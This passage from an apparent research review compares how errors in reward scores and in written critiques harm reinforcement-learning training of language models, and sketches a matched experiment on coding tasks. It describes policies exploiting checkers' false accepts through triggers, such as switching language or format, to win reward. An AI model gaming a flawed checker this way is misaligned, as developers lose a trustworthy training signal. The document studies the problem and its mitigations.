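| Random errors | Usually slower learning; losses from almost nothing to about 30 points | Untested at set rates |
| Systematic errors | Delay from false rejects; plateau or collapse from false accepts that the policy can trigger | Untested |
| False alarms on good answers | Mostly delay, even when the checker rejected all English answers | Harmful flips in single revisions; effect on a trained policy untested |
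| Missed faults | 99.4% of answers accepted and 2.2% correct in one small experiment | About two points lost when a length limit cut most critiques short |
| Dependence on an outcome check | Partial audits, or regular use of a true checker, prevented most of the harm | The same false critiques with and without a check: untested |
| How easily a person can find the error | Researchers found wrong answer keys by redoing the tasks | People removed some hallucinated bugs and left others; rate untested |

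The closest evidence on random errors in critiques comes from the Critique Fine-Tuning study, which did not include a training run on accurate critiques for comparison. The theory gives some reason to expect unrelated false claims to partly cancel out, but this remains a prediction.

The gap in the second row matters most, because repeated errors ruined policies in the score experiments, while rare triggers with a negative C mostly did no harm. Rarity may protect a policy less when the error is in a critique, because the critic can keep suggesting a mistake that the policy would seldom make by itself.

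False alarms look mild in the score column because the policy can usually give a correct answer another way, by changing its format or even its language. The evidence in the critique column comes from single revisions, such as Bui's, and nobody trained a model on the broken answers. Critique-GRPO and MulFeRL hardly test the effect either, because they use critiques only when every attempt has failed.

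When a score misses a fault, the update makes the whole answer more likely, including the fault. A critique that omits a fault often leaves the policy as likely to make that fault as before, though some methods also train the policy to repeat whatever the critic approved. The two-point loss in the table comes from CriticOPD and does not isolate the effect of omission.

A score can't be used to check itself, so correcting it requires a second source of truth. Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect checker on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to delay learning where it would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. The policies usually kept using the trigger but also learned to give correct answers. For critiques, MulFeRL's results with a weak critic are encouraging, but they don't measure how much its check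 contributes.

The last row is the hardest to fill fairly because no study has given people the same mistaken judgments both as scores and as critiques and recorded how many they caught or how long it took. Zhu and Kang could find wrong entries in an answer key only by working out the answers again, since the errors can't be found from the training record alone. With a critique, the reader at least knows where to look, though the contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts still missed some false claims.

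### The missing matched experiment

These results can't establish which kind of error does more harm, because the two groups of studies measure different things. Studies of scores add errors at a known rate and measure the harm, while studies of critiques mostly remove the content or make it less specific and measure how much of the benefit disappears.

The studies also cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Much of the critique research relies on the same models, so results peculiar to Qwen could mislead us about errors in both scores and critiques.

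A matched experiment would start with one judge and one set of judgments. Programming tasks would suit it, because hidden tests can show whether a program is correct. The judge would read each attempt and write a critique with a verdict. The researchers would then introduce mistakes by a fixed rule. For instance, the judge might claim that every loop over `range(len(...))` runs one step too far, and fail the program for it. The policy would receive only the resulting 0 in one arm, and the critique that explains the 0 in the other. Since the policy changes during training, the researchers would have to apply the rule to new attempts the same way in both arms.

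GRPO learns from numbers and self-distillation learns from text, so if each arm used its own method, a difference in results could come from either the error or the algorithm. A third arm could use self-distillation with only "this answer is wrong" in place of the critique. Comparing this arm with the full-critique arm would show the effect of the false explanation, and comparing it with the score arm would show the effect of the training method.

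Each arm also needs a run without mistakes, since training on accurate critiques may work better than training on accurate scores. Suppose that training on scores led to 60% accuracy without mistakes and 55% with them, while training on critiques led to 66% and 58% (invented figures). The mistakes would have lowered accuracy by 8 points in the critique arm and 5 in the score arm, but a developer who has to use this judge should still choose critiques.

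The researchers could then vary one thing at a time, by spreading the same number of mistakes over many unrelated claims instead of repeating one, switching an outcome check on and off, or testing missed faults separately from false alarms. Misdiagnosis would be especially informative. If the judge rightly fails a program but blames the wrong line, the score arm still gets a correct score, so any damage in the critique arm must come from the critique's text.

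With the repeated claim about `range`, the score experiments suggest that the policy in the first arm would probably stop writing loops with `range` and use `for x in numbers` instead, just as Qwen switched to Chinese. Its programs would still be right. The policy in the critique arm could make the same change, or it could follow the advice and drop the last number from every list.
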